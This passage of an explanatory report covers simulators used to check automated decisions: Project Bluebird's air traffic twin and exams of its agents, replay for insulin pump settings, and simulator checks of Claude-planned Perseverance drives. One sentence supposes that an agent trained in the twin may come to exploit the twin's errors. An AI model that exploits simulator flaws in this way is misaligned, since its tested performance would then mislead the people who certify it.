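Controllers on the ground do not know an aircraft's weight, the exact wind around it or how quickly the pilot will respond. A simulator that made one fixed prediction per clearance would leave out this uncertainty. An agent trained on such predictions could learn the exact paths the simulator always produces and then do badly with real traffic.

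The twin starts from the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), a standard performance model from the European agency Eurocontrol. Leaving out a correction for air temperature, BADA calculates the rate of climb or descent as

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=\frac{(T-D)\,V}{mg}\,f$$

where $h$ is height, $T$ thrust, $D$ drag, $V$ airspeed through the air, $m$ mass and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The factor $f$ accounts for the division of energy between changing height and changing speed. With one set of values per aircraft type, every Boeing 737-800 that starts from the same height under the same conditions descends in the same way.

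Bluebird replaces some of these fixed values with ones learned from recorded flights. For a descent, the drag becomes

$$D(h)=\mu_D(h)+\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i(h)$$

Here $\mu_D(h)$ is the average drag at each height, and the curves $\phi_i$ describe the main ways individual flights differ from it. For each simulated flight, the program draws the weights $\alpha_i$ at random from a distribution fitted to real flights of that type. It varies airspeed similarly, and for a climb it adjusts thrust instead of drag. Repeating the draw produces many descents from the same starting point, some steeper than others, and the BADA equation keeps them physically plausible.

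The simulation withholds other information that a controller would not have. The agent sees the forecast wind, but the aircraft fly through a "true" wind that may differ, and a simulated pilot can respond late or misunderstand a clearance. The twin can also run with average values instead of random draws, which gives a single most likely path, closer to what a what-if probe displays.

### Checking the twin against reality

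*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* sets out how the team intends to show that the twin is good enough for training and testing agents. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and lists the evidence that would be needed to support each.

Engineers compare the processed data with the real world, then the replay with the processed data, and then the predicted paths with the replay, so that they can trace an error to its source. For example, NATS's system sometimes labels a "descend when ready" clearance as "descend now" by default. The simulated aircraft would then start down immediately while the real one waited, and the prediction would look wrong even though the model of the aircraft was accurate. The team corrects the labels by using radar data to measure how long pilots waited.

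The tests of the predicted paths differ in what they compare and in how strict they are:

| Prediction | Compared with | Measures | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of NATS's training simulator | Logs of trainees' exercises | Horizontal and vertical distance | 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet |
| Most likely path | Recorded flights | Errors along the path, across it and in height, plus speed and rate of descent | More accurate than BADA |
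| Range of possible paths | Recorded flights | Difference between the two distributions; share of flights inside the predicted range | No fixed limit for the difference; a 95% range should contain 95% of flights |

Only the first row has a tolerance in miles and feet, and it compares one simulator with another. Instructors suggested this tolerance because they considered errors of that size too small to change which aircraft come into conflict in the exercises. Its limits are half the separation minimum, so if two aircraft are each 2.5 nautical miles out in opposite directions, the distance between them is wrong by the full 5. The average errors that Carvell and colleagues report are much smaller, at 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles and 10 to 37 feet for the three exercises they used to assess agents. In the worst of the three, 7.9% of the aircraft exceeded the tolerance. The team checked such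 aircraft by hand to make sure that the errors neither created nor removed a conflict.

Agreement with real flights is looser. Pepper and colleagues tested the most likely path on a week of descending Boeing 737-800s:

| Average error | Digital twin | BADA |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 16.8 knots | 23.0 knots |
| Rate of descent | 566 feet a minute | 1,009 feet a minute |

The twin cut the error in the rate of descent by 44%. But an error of 566 feet a minute lasting two minutes would put the predicted height off by more than 1,100 feet, which exceeds the vertical separation minimum. Beating BADA is therefore not enough for a tool that has to judge whether two aircraft will miss each other. The comparison may also overstate the twin's advantage. The test week began on 1 July 2019 and, according to the framework, the training data covers July to September 2019, so the model may have learned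 from some of the flights it was tested on.

To test the range of possible paths, the team used descents it had kept out of the training data. It compared how long simulated and real aircraft took to reach the bottom of their descent. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.158, which means that at some point the share of aircraft that had finished descending differed by about 16 percentage points. The average shift in time needed to turn one distribution into the other was 31.8 seconds. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute loses about 800 feet in that time.

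The framework sets no pass mark for these distances, and its developers do not yet claim to have shown that the twin is good enough for its purpose. They plan to check whether 95% of real flights fall inside the predicted 95% range. They also want to limit the width of that range, since a model could otherwise pass by making it very wide. The tests on recorded flights restart each prediction from the real position after six seconds or at the next clearance. Good results over six seconds would be weak evidence that an 18-minute projection is accurate, because errors build up over time.

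The twin does not yet support holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, or clearances that take effect at a certain distance from a point. It treats an instruction to fly at 250 knots or more as an instruction to fly at exactly 250. It includes the busy lower airspace around London's airports only in simplified form, and researchers have to set up emergencies such as radio failures by hand. Its model also describes each aircraft type rather than the individual aircraft, so if a flight has climbed slowly for ten minutes, the model does not predict a slower climb for the next five.

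It is also unsettled whether engineers can approve the twin and an agent separately. An agent trained in the twin may come to rely on the twin's errors, and neither testing the twin alone nor testing the agent inside it would necessarily reveal this.

### Two agents take the trainees' exam

Every new NATS trainee takes a five-month basic course with about 30 practice exercises on a simulator and final exams. Carvell and colleagues adapted the course for agents with help from working controllers and instructors. The exercises take place in Medway, a fictional sector that the college designed to be realistic and challenging.

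The two exam rounds in 2025 covered only two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules drawn from interviews with experts, training material and instructors' comments. Falcon describes each aircraft's route as a series of points and heights, then improves the routes by evolutionary search. Neither uses reinforcement learning. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a reinforcement learning agent that the project has trained in the twin, but the exams did not include it.

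Each agent controlled three 30-minute exercises that the college keeps hidden from trainees before the exam. An instructor watched each run, wrote a report and graded the agent on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then used the reports to give an overall grade for each skill. The college normally judges six skills, but the team left out communication and human factors, such as a trainee's attitude and resilience.

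| Agent and exam | Skills graded satisfactory | Skills graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

A candidate needs a satisfactory grade in every skill, so both agents failed. Coordination means delivering aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and height. Falcon did this perfectly because its designers required it of every route. Hawk missed the agreed height three times in January, once badly enough to involve two other sectors. The assessor also saw Hawk plan for immediate conflicts but not always for the wider traffic. The developers changed Hawk's rules so that it detects conflicts earlier and positions aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft left at the right height.

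In grading safety, the assessors objected that the agents had not *ensured* separation, though they recorded no case in which either agent let two aircraft get too close. Controllers learn to give clearances that remain safe even if the controller says nothing more and the wind, the pilot's reaction or the rate of climb differs from what was expected. The direct climb to 36,000 feet in the example above fails this standard even when the aircraft climbs fast enough. One assessment of Hawk found six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance.

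The standard amounts to a roll-out followed by a stress test. In the roll-out, no further instructions follow the first action. In the stress test, $S$ must stay at or above 1 for every plausible flight path, not just the most likely one. The twin includes an automatic measure of this kind, which widens the uncertainty around each path and checks whether separation still holds without intervention.

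Judging the method as well as the outcome makes better use of a short exam. Falcon controlled traffic for an hour and a half without a loss of separation. If such losses occur at random at a constant rate, that result is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as two an hour:

$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.5\text{ hours}}\approx 2\text{ per hour}$$

No air traffic service would accept anything near that rate. Instructors who count risky clearances can find a fault long before it causes a loss of separation.

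The grades depend on human judgement, so Carvell and colleagues tested how well instructors agreed. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The average rank correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Agreement was far better than chance and about as consistent for agents as for people. But a single grade could still depend on which instructor gave it, which is a good reason for the college to have an assessor review three written reports.

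Hawk's improvement is encouraging, but its developers had received detailed comments on the January exam, so the result would be weaker evidence if the August exam used the same three exercises. The exam is also a limited test of how agents handle uncertainty, because in these exercises the twin moves the aircraft with its copy of the college simulator, which has none of the random variation described above. A satisfactory grade therefore does not show that an agent can cope with the range of climbs and descents in real traffic.

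In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, gives another reason for the first failures. The team had to shorten one agent's planning horizon to keep up with an exam in real time, and the agent then struggled with long-term planning. Cannon attributes this to limited processing power, not the agent's method. The distinction hardly mattered for the exam, because a controller cannot wait for a better plan while the aircraft keep moving.

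### The live shadow trial

A shadow trial gives an agent live data but no control over the real system. In *Aerospace America*, Karp and Iannotta described Bluebird's plan for one in 2026. Flight data would leave the Swanwick operations room through a one-way connection. The agent would send its clearances only to simulated aircraft in the twin, and researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty.

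The team had already run a rehearsal with recorded traffic, in which an agent controlled a sector between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers directed the sector above it. The Turing Institute called the results promising. The controllers' comments also exposed mistakes in the digital twin, such as aircraft arriving from an unrealistic direction.

There appears to be no public report of the live trial as of early December 2026. In January, the framework still listed the trial among the project's aims, and the team had recently gained access to live data and was developing the twin's ability to handle it. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), published in March, reports two national awards for the project but does not mention a trial. The trial may have taken place without an announcement.

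If it goes ahead, it will test several things that recorded traffic cannot. The agent will have to use forecast winds, because the more accurate reconstructions of past weather are not available in time. The software will have to detect late or missing data. The framework also includes a proposed alert for when traffic falls outside the conditions the twin was built for, so that an agent can avoid relying on the twin's predictions.

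A shadow trial cannot show what the agent's clearances would have done to real aircraft. If the agent and the controller both send a flight to 35,000 feet at the same moment, researchers can compare the simulated climb with the real one. If the agent chooses a turn instead, the real aircraft never makes that turn, and the only evidence that it was safe or saved fuel comes from the twin. The more the agent's decisions differ from the controllers', the more the result depends on the twin. A fair report would therefore state how often the agent and controllers agreed, and give the twin's measured error for those cases.

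### From testing agents to advising controllers

Bluebird's researchers think a fully independent AI controller is a long way off. Marc Thomas of NATS told Karp and Iannotta that an agent could help human controllers make decisions in the medium term. Controllers could then use the twin to run a full look-ahead check on the agent's clearances.

Parts of this already exist. Assessors can take over individual flights and see an agent's planned routes on a display like a controller's own, which marks the other aircraft that influenced each decision. The framework also considers explanations based on the smallest change that would have altered a decision, such as "the agent would not have turned flight A if flight B had been 1,000 feet higher." Such an explanation helps a controller understand the proposal but does not show how the rejected clearances would have turned out.

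Time is a harder constraint. Pepper and colleagues report that the twin simulates a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so an 18-minute roll-out takes about 22 seconds. Comparing five clearances with 20 random variations each would take 36 minutes on one machine. A useful tool would therefore need to run the simulations in parallel or simulate only the few aircraft that a clearance affects. iFACTS avoids most of this computation by projecting one path for each flight.

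Decisions about whole flows of traffic leave more time to compare options, and the United States is introducing AI for these decisions first. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration has bought an $875 million system called SMART for traffic managers, who plan routes and schedules across the airspace. Controllers will still keep individual aircraft apart. SMART combines data from more than 200 sources, including weather and runway closures, and recommends routes that a manager can accept or reject. A trial will begin at three major airports around Washington. Don Beyer, a local congressman, has objected that the system is unproven.

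## Insulin delivery: patients replay their own data before changing settings

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to supply it themselves. In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a controller calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The patient still reports meals to the pump and chooses its settings. These include the basal rate, which is the steady background supply of insulin, and the carbohydrate ratio, which is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. An extra dose for a meal or a high reading is called a bolus.

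Engineers design most of these controllers from equations and explicit rules. Many use model predictive control, which simulates possible doses at each step and delivers the best one. Trained controllers are still experimental. The consent form *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023) describes a neural network designed to make dosing decisions similar to a conventional controller's, and notes that US regulators had approved neither. Tundra Space's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* lists a 2025 trial of a reinforcement-learning module added to an existing controller, with 16 participants planned.

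The controller doses insulin day and night, so nobody approves each dose. The patient is the operator for the slower decision of whether to change the settings. A program may propose new settings, and the patient can try them on data from past days before entering them in the pump.

### Re-running the same days

Replay starts with a record of glucose, insulin and meals. Software fits a model of the body to that record, changes one setting, and simulates the same days again. ReplayBG, a research tool that Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, describe and use, builds on a classic pair of equations called the minimal model. In its basic form,

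$$\frac{dG}{dt}=-(S_G+X)\,G+S_G\,G_b+\frac{R_a}{V},\qquad \frac{dX}{dt}=-p_2\bigl(X-S_I\,(I-I_b)\bigr)$$

Here $G$ is blood glucose, $G_b$ is its baseline, and $S_G$ is the rate at which glucose returns to baseline without extra insulin. Glucose from food enters the blood at rate $R_a$ and spreads through a volume $V$. $X$ is the effect of insulin. It responds to how far the insulin level $I$ is above its baseline $I_b$, with a delay that depends on $p_2$. The most important value specific to each patient is $S_I$, their sensitivity to insulin. Further equations describe how insulin travels from under the skin into the blood and how carbohydrate leaves the gut. Fitting means finding the values that make the simulated glucose match the sensor's record.

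For a patient with an automated system, the replay has to include the controller. If a new setting lowers glucose at noon, the controller will deliver less insulin at one o'clock, so the recorded doses no longer apply.

The main KPI is time in range, the share of the time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Consider an invented patient whose pump gives one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate. A replay of two weeks might compare this setting with two stronger ones:

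| Carbohydrate ratio | Below 70 | In range | Above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 g per unit (present setting) | 2% | 70% | 28% |
| 9 g per unit | 3% | 74% | 23% |
| 8 g per unit | 7% | 75% | 18% |

A program that maximised time in range would propose 8 grams. Compared with 9 grams, 8 grams adds 14 minutes a day in range but also almost an hour a day of low glucose, which can lead to confusion or loss of consciousness. Most patients would probably choose 9 grams, and they need the first column to see why.

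### What replay holds fixed

Replay normally keeps the recorded meals, exercise and other behaviour. This is reasonable for breakfast, which a patient would probably have eaten under any setting, but wrong for anything the patient did in response to their glucose level.

Suppose the recording shows that a patient's glucose fell to 60 one afternoon and the patient ate 15 grams of sugar to raise it. With a weaker setting, glucose might have stayed above 90 and the patient would have eaten nothing, but the replay still adds the sugar and predicts a peak that would not have occurred. With a stronger setting, simulated glucose might fall to 45, but the replay still adds only 15 grams, although a real patient would probably eat more. Both errors make the present setting look better than its alternatives. Replayed air traffic has a similar problem, because the recorded aircraft cannot react to an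 agent's decisions.

Patients also act on plans that the record may not contain. In *New model of glucose-insulin regulation characterizes effects of physical activity*, one participant took no insulin for a meal before exercising for 41 minutes, probably because of the planned session. The researchers replayed that day with shorter and longer sessions. The simulation shows what the exercise does to glucose, but someone planning only 21 minutes might well have taken some insulin. Another replay in the same study, with lunch or its bolus halved or increased by half, is easier to trust. The differences shrank over the afternoon and almost vanished after dinner, so an error in one meal need not make the rest of the simulated day inaccurate.

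Missing meal records cause a different error. Prendin and colleagues mention a person who logged only 31 of at least 141 expected meals. Unlogged meals leave unexplained rises in glucose, and fitting the model to them may produce an estimate of insulin sensitivity that is too low. Replays would then understate the effect of extra insulin and make a stronger setting look safer than it is.

A close match to the recorded day does not rule out such errors. *A Real-Time Digital Twin for Type 1 Diabetes using Simulation-Based Inference* (Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares ReplayBG with a method that estimates a patient's parameters by learning from simulated records. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true glucose value.

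| Method | The fitted day | The next day | Altered meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReplayBG | 6.7% | 20.2% | 15.1% |
| Simulation-based inference | 12.6% | 14.8% | 12.7% |

ReplayBG reproduced the fitted day best, but the other method was more accurate on the next day and with altered meals. When a model is fitted very closely to one day's data, its estimates of the patient's physiology can include the effects of sensor noise and unrecorded events. An almost perfect reproduction of yesterday's curve therefore gives a patient little reason to trust the predicted curve for a new setting just as much.

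Nobody can check that second curve directly, because a patient cannot repeat the same day with different settings. Researchers can instead test predictions in simulated patients or observe what happens after a real patient's settings change. Few studies have done the latter. *PhysioSeq2Seq* (2026) cites a review of eight digital twins for type 1 diabetes that listed the lack of real-world validation among the most serious barriers to their use.

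### The 2025 trial

Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia gave patients replay in a six-month trial and published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in May 2025. The 72 participants used Control-IQ, a commercial insulin delivery system. According to the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Adaptive Biobehavioral Control (ABC) in a Closed-Loop System (ABC-WIT)*, everyone was to go through three phases:

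| Phase | Length | Reports on glucose and risks | New settings proposed every two weeks | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ alone | 2 weeks | No | No | No |
| With information | 4 weeks | Yes | No | No |
| Full package | 16 weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One started with Control-IQ alone and finished with the full package, and the other went through the phases in reverse.

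With the full package, time in range rose from 72% to 77%, or 72 more minutes a day, according to UVA Health's *Interactive Artificial Pancreas Better Controls Type 1 Diabetes Using Digital Twins*. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over recent months, fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. UVA Health presents these figures as changes among people who used the package, not as a difference between the two groups. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Digital Twin Technology Enhances Blood Sugar Control in Type 1 Diabetes* reports that the risk of low glucose did not increase and that people with poorer control at the start appeared to benefit most. Only one participant dropped out.

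The design cannot isolate the effect of replay, because replay always came together with the proposals made every two weeks. Information alone brought no benefit beyond Control-IQ, according to Managed Healthcare Executive, so the gain probably came from something else in the package. A program that adjusted the pump every two weeks without showing patients any simulation might have achieved the same result.

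*From narratives to numbers and back*, a commentary on the psychology of diabetes technology, nevertheless credits the adjustments people made after replaying scenarios. This is plausible, but testing it would require a comparison group that received the proposals without replay. A log of how often patients rejected or changed a proposal after simulating it would also help.

Managed Healthcare Executive reports that improvements lasted for up to six weeks after the package ended. For the group that started with the package, the trial had only six weeks left at that point. Patients may have learned something lasting from replay, or their pumps may have kept the improved settings. Either way, this group still benefited from the package in the later phases, so comparing those phases with the first would tend to understate the package's effect.

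Other features of the design could have made the package look better than it was. Participants knew which phase they were in, and the full package ran four times as long as the information phase, which gave people longer to improve. The university that ran the trial had also developed the technology.

Replay may also work mainly as training. BiotechHunter's *Adaptive Biobehavioral Control (ABC) of Automated Insulin Delivery*, the registry entry for a 2021 pilot with 31 people, describes replay as a way to teach users how carbohydrate and insulin act. Someone who learns from a month of simulations that late snacks cause most of their high readings may improve without using replay to test a proposed setting. That improvement would not show that testing proposals in simulation catches bad ones.

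*A digital twin enhanced decision support system* reports a randomised trial of a simulation-assisted bolus calculator, which comes closer to checking individual actions. After four weeks, the calculator's users had 7% more time in range than the control group and about a third as many episodes of low glucose. The tool helped even though its simulator had an average error of 19.2% at 60 minutes, or about 29 mg/dL at a glucose level of 150, and larger errors at longer horizons. Like the larger trial, this one tested the whole tool, so it does not show what patients gained from seeing a prediction.

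### Good forecasts and wrong effects

In March 2026, Kovatchev told a diabetes conference that the field should move from metabolic models to data-driven AI, according to the UVA Center for Diabetes Technology's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn't Automation* (2026). More than 1.4 million people now produce glucose and insulin data every five minutes, which is enough to train large models. But the change would remove a safeguard. In the minimal model, $S_I$ is positive, so more insulin always lowers glucose. A neural network has to learn this relationship from records, and it can learn the opposite.

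The reason is that patients do not take insulin at random. They take it with meals, in proportion to the carbohydrate, and when their glucose is already high. Suppose that over the next hour each gram of carbohydrate raises a patient's glucose by 1.5 mg/dL and each unit of insulin lowers it by 10. For $C$ grams and $U$ units, the change is

$$\Delta G=1.5\,C-10\,U$$

If the patient always takes one unit per 10 grams, then $C=10U$, and every meal in the record satisfies

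$$\Delta G=15\,U-10\,U=5\,U$$

A model that ignores food and predicts a *rise* of 5 mg/dL per unit of insulin fits these records perfectly, as does any formula $aC+bU$ with $10a+b=5$. If the habit never varies, more data from this patient can't show which formula is right. The formulas give different predictions only for doses that depart from the habit. For two extra units without food, the true formula predicts a fall of 20 mg/dL, and the one that ignores food predicts a rise of 10.

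Statisticians call this problem confounding, and they write the two questions differently:

$$E[G\mid U=u]\qquad\text{and}\qquad E[G\mid \mathrm{do}(U=u)]$$

The first is the expected glucose when the patient is *observed* to take dose $u$, which also suggests that there was a meal. The second is the expected glucose if someone *sets* the dose to $u$ and changes nothing else. The first is enough for a forecast, but a look-ahead check requires the second. Patients' habits vary, so their data contain some information about the separate effects of the dose and the meal, but it can be weak, and unlogged meals make it weaker.

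Prendin and colleagues showed the consequence with data from one person with unusually complete records. They trained two small neural networks on six weeks of data and tested them on ten days. The networks differed only in that one first converted insulin and carbohydrate into estimates of how much of each was still active in the body. For predictions 60 minutes ahead, the typical error was 33.45 mg/dL for this network and 33.16 for the simpler one, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the simpler one.

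Yet the simpler network had learned that insulin raises glucose. The researchers then put each network into a program that could suggest a correction two hours after a meal if glucose was above 180. It tried a range of doses $i$ and chose the one with the lowest cost:

$$J(i)=(\hat g(i)-120)^2+10\,i^2$$

where $\hat g(i)$ is the predicted glucose after dose $i$. The second term discourages large doses. If the prediction is already above 120 and rises with the dose, both terms grow, and the best dose is always zero. The program with the simpler network accordingly never suggested any insulin. With the other network it usually suggested one correction, and in a ReplayBG simulation median time in range rose from 60.9% to 80.7% with the 30-minute forecasts. Only five post-meal periods from one patient qualified for this test, and the improvement is itself a simulated result. The example still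 shows that two models can be almost equally accurate and give very different advice.

### Auditing the response to a dose

In an October 2026 audit, *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues looked for this fault in more patients. They trained a separate neural network for each of 13 people in a Manchester dataset and 12 in an Ohio one. They used the first 60% of each person's record for training, the next 20% to select the best version of the network, and the last 20% for testing. They repeated the training five times from different random starting points.

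They tried two measures that might make a network respond properly to treatment. Masking hides some of the past glucose readings during training, so that the network cannot rely on them alone. The directional penalty adds a cost whenever more insulin raises the prediction. If $f(X)$ is the prediction for input $X$, and $X^{+}$ is the same input with 50% more active insulin, the penalty for insulin is the average of

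$$\max\bigl(0,\;f(X^{+})-f(X)\bigr)$$

A similar term penalises predictions that fall when carbohydrate increases.

The dose-response audit itself changes only the insulin and observes which way the prediction moves:

1. Take ten random moments from a participant's test data.
2. From each one, run the network forward for two hours with 2, 4, 6, 10 or 15 extra units of active insulin, which then decay over time.
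3. For each dose, average the change in predicted glucose over the ten moments.
4. Fit a straight line through the five averages.

The slope of the line is the predicted effect of one more unit, and it should be negative. Every dose is tested at the same ten moments, so if glucose is already falling at some of them, that trend shifts all five averages equally and leaves the slope unchanged.

The table compares these slopes with the typical forecast error, which weights large misses more heavily than small ones. The "last value" baseline predicts that glucose will not change.

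| Model | Error at 120 minutes, Manchester / Ohio (mg/dL) | Slope, Manchester / Ohio (mg/dL per unit) |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 58.9 / 58.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Plain network | 64.2 / 67.9 | −1.98 / −0.52 |
| Masking only | 66.4 / 73.0 | +0.07 / +1.70 |
| Penalty only | 75.0 / 88.1 | −7.06 / −7.27 |
| Masking and penalty | 69.3 / 72.5 | −5.24 / −3.37 |

Holding the last value constant predicted glucose more accurately than every neural network at both 60 and 120 minutes in both groups. This method is useless for choosing a dose, because it predicts the same glucose whatever the patient does. Among the networks in the table, the one with the strongest response to insulin had the largest forecast error. Selecting a twin by forecast error would therefore have favoured the models least useful for a look-ahead check.

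The networks did worse partly because they were trained to predict only five minutes ahead, so their errors accumulated over a two-hour roll-out. When Ibrahim and colleagues retrained the plain network on longer roll-outs, its error at 120 minutes fell to 60.1 in Manchester and 63.5 in Ohio, still above the baseline. A simple linear model did better than the baseline in Manchester, with an error of 52.6, but became unstable in Ohio, where its error was 89.1.

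The slope had the wrong sign in the network with masking but no penalty. The plain network also had no penalty, but its average slope was weakly negative, so omitting the directional constraint does not always reverse the response. Masking may have made the confounding worse, because when recent glucose is hidden from the network, an insulin dose can serve as a proxy for high glucose. The study did not test this explanation. Adding the penalty made the slope more negative with and without masking.

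Averages also hide individual failures. The slope had the wrong sign for 11 of the 25 participants with masking only, for 6 with the plain network, and for 1 with both measures. In one illustration, the researchers simulated a 15-unit overdose for a participant from each group, and the masking-only network predicted that glucose would *rise* into the high range. Each twin needs its own audit because patients rely on their own twin.

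A similar test with 15 to 90 grams of carbohydrate gave the same ranking. The network with both measures made the fewest direction errors, followed by the plain network and then the one with only masking.

### How much a pass would mean

Ibrahim and colleagues stress that the audit tests only direction, so a network can pass it while getting the size of the effect badly wrong. The Manchester participants' recorded settings imply that one unit eventually lowers glucose by an average of 32.1 mg/dL. By the study's decay formula, about half of a dose acts within two hours, which suggests a fall of roughly 16 mg/dL per unit in that time. The network with both measures predicted about 5 mg/dL. This comparison is rough, but an error of that size would be dangerous. A patient relying on the network to lower glucose by 50 mg/dL in two hours would take more than nine units, while the recorded settings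 suggest about three.

The researchers gave everyone the same doses, although one unit has about five times as much effect in the most sensitive Manchester participant as in the least sensitive. They also found no significant link between a participant's recorded sensitivity and the network's slope. A stricter audit would scale the doses to each patient and compare the size and timing of the response with clinical data. This matters most for physiological models, which automatically pass a test that checks only the direction of the response.

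Ibrahim and colleagues report further limits. The groups were small, and the networks gave single predictions without uncertainty ranges. The carbohydrate inputs used the same absorption rate for every meal, although a fatty meal can take several times as long to absorb as simple sugar. The team had looked at the Manchester test data more than once while developing the method, so the Ohio results are more reliable confirmation. The network with both measures beat the plain one by a statistically significant margin only in Ohio, and the researchers could not explain why the two datasets differed. They also tested only one family of networks, trained separately for each patient. Models trained on many patients, or designed to predict two hours ahead in a single step, might forecast better than the last-value baseline. These models would still need an audit, because better forecasts do not remove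 the confounding.

Some developers already use neural twins to choose advice. *Human-in-the-loop AI predictive digital twin to extend virtual precision diabetes care* (Wang, Faruqui and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to predict next-day glucose and weight in people with type 2 diabetes, and a search for the diet and activity with the best predicted result. The team judged the network by its forecasts, at least 80% of which fell in the most accurate zone of a standard clinical chart. A nurse reviewed every recommendation before it went out by text message. In a trial with 19 people, those who received the messages lost 5.9 pounds on average, against 3.6 in the control group, and glucose stayed stable in both. The accuracy figure does not show whether the network correctly predicts the effect of changing a person's diet. The nurse could reject an unsafe meal plan, but would have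 had more trouble noticing that a sensible-looking one rested on a wrong prediction.

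## Perseverance: checking an AI-planned drive before sending it to Mars

The engineers who drive NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars cannot step in while a drive is going wrong, because signals take too long to travel between the planets. *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) gives the one-way signal time as roughly 4 to 24 minutes, depending on where the planets are. In December 2025 it was about 20 minutes, so a reply to a picture would have reached the rover at least 40 minutes after the rover took it. Perseverance averages about 93 metres an hour when it steers itself, so it would have moved about 62 metres by then. The engineers therefore send the commands for a whole drive at once and see the result afterwards.

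### Preparing an ordinary drive

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) operates the Perseverance rover, which landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021. The rover's drivers, called rover planners, study the terrain and the rover's condition, then lay out a series of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover starts a new set of instructions. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), waypoints are usually no more than 100 metres apart. Planners can also mark keep-out zones, which the rover must avoid, and keep-in zones, which it must not leave.

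They also decide how much to leave to the rover. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, break down the distance driven up to 11 December 2025 by driving mode. The main ones are:

| Mode | What the rover does | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Maps the ground ahead and steers around obstacles and keep-out zones | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Maps the ground ahead but stops at an obstacle | 0.6% |
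| Unguarded | Follows the commanded path whatever its cameras show | 23.4% |

(The paper's text says that over 90% of driving has been autonomous, presumably under a wider definition than the first row.) An unguarded drive needs the most thorough rehearsal on Earth, because the rover will not steer around a rock that the planners overlooked.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes a simulation that the mission uses every day to confirm that the commands are accurate. Changes to the driving software go through slower tests, on a detailed engineering model of the rover on Earth and in Monte Carlo studies, which repeat a simulation many times with random variations.

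One such change concerned steep ground. When Perseverance landed, its software would not steer the rover up slopes of more than 16 degrees, a limit that engineers had based on an earlier test rover's worst performance in pure sand dunes. For two months in the spring of 2024, steeper slopes and denser rocks ruled out self-driving. JPL relaxed limits of this kind after Monte Carlo studies indicated that overall performance would not suffer. But the engineering model could not drive for part of the test period because engineers had removed some of its wheel motors for another experiment. The mission still installed the new software in August 2025 and kept untested features switched off wherever it could.

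### The drives of 8 and 10 December 2025

For two drives that December, JPL handed most of the route planning to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Engineers first gave it data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then used images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera orbiting Mars, and slope data from elevation models to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, reviewed and revised its waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers ran the commands through the simulation, reviewed the route and sent it.

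Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours.

According to Anthropic, the engineers found that the plans needed only minor changes. Anthropic describes one of them, in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Pictures from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, so the planners split the route more precisely there. Anthropic does not credit the simulation with this correction.

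JPL's announcement describes a smaller human role, saying that the AI worked "without the input of human route planners" and used the same imagery and data as they do. This is hard to reconcile with the AI's lack of ground-level images, or with NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*, which shows that human drivers planned the first stretch of the 10 December route using images of the surface ahead. A fairer description is that Claude planned the long stretch visible from orbit, while people planned the start and corrected the rest.

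The engineers estimate that this way of working would halve route-planning time. The figure is plausible, but neither account includes a measurement or the time the review took.

### What half a million variables can establish

JPL says its engineers ran the drive commands through a digital twin of the rover and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the flight software. Telemetry variables are the readings a spacecraft sends back about itself. Anthropic says the simulation also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route. *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* (Kuthunur) reports that the twin confirmed the rover could carry out the plan safely.

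JPL runs the simulator and makes the narrowest claim, so its claim is the one to rely on. The broader claims may also be true in a limited sense. A simulator with a terrain map can flag a slope that is too steep or a mapped boulder, but not hazards missing from the map.

The figure of 500,000 counts the rover variables that the engineers checked, not the kinds of ground they tried. If the map treats loose sand as firm soil, every variable can look normal because the simulator has calculated them all for the wrong ground. JPL's announcement also gives no figures for how closely the twin's predictions match real drives. Project Bluebird's framework requires evidence of this kind for its air traffic twin.

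| What the planners need to know | Evidence before the drive | Evidence during the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Will the flight software run the commands? | Digital twin | The rover's own fault checks |
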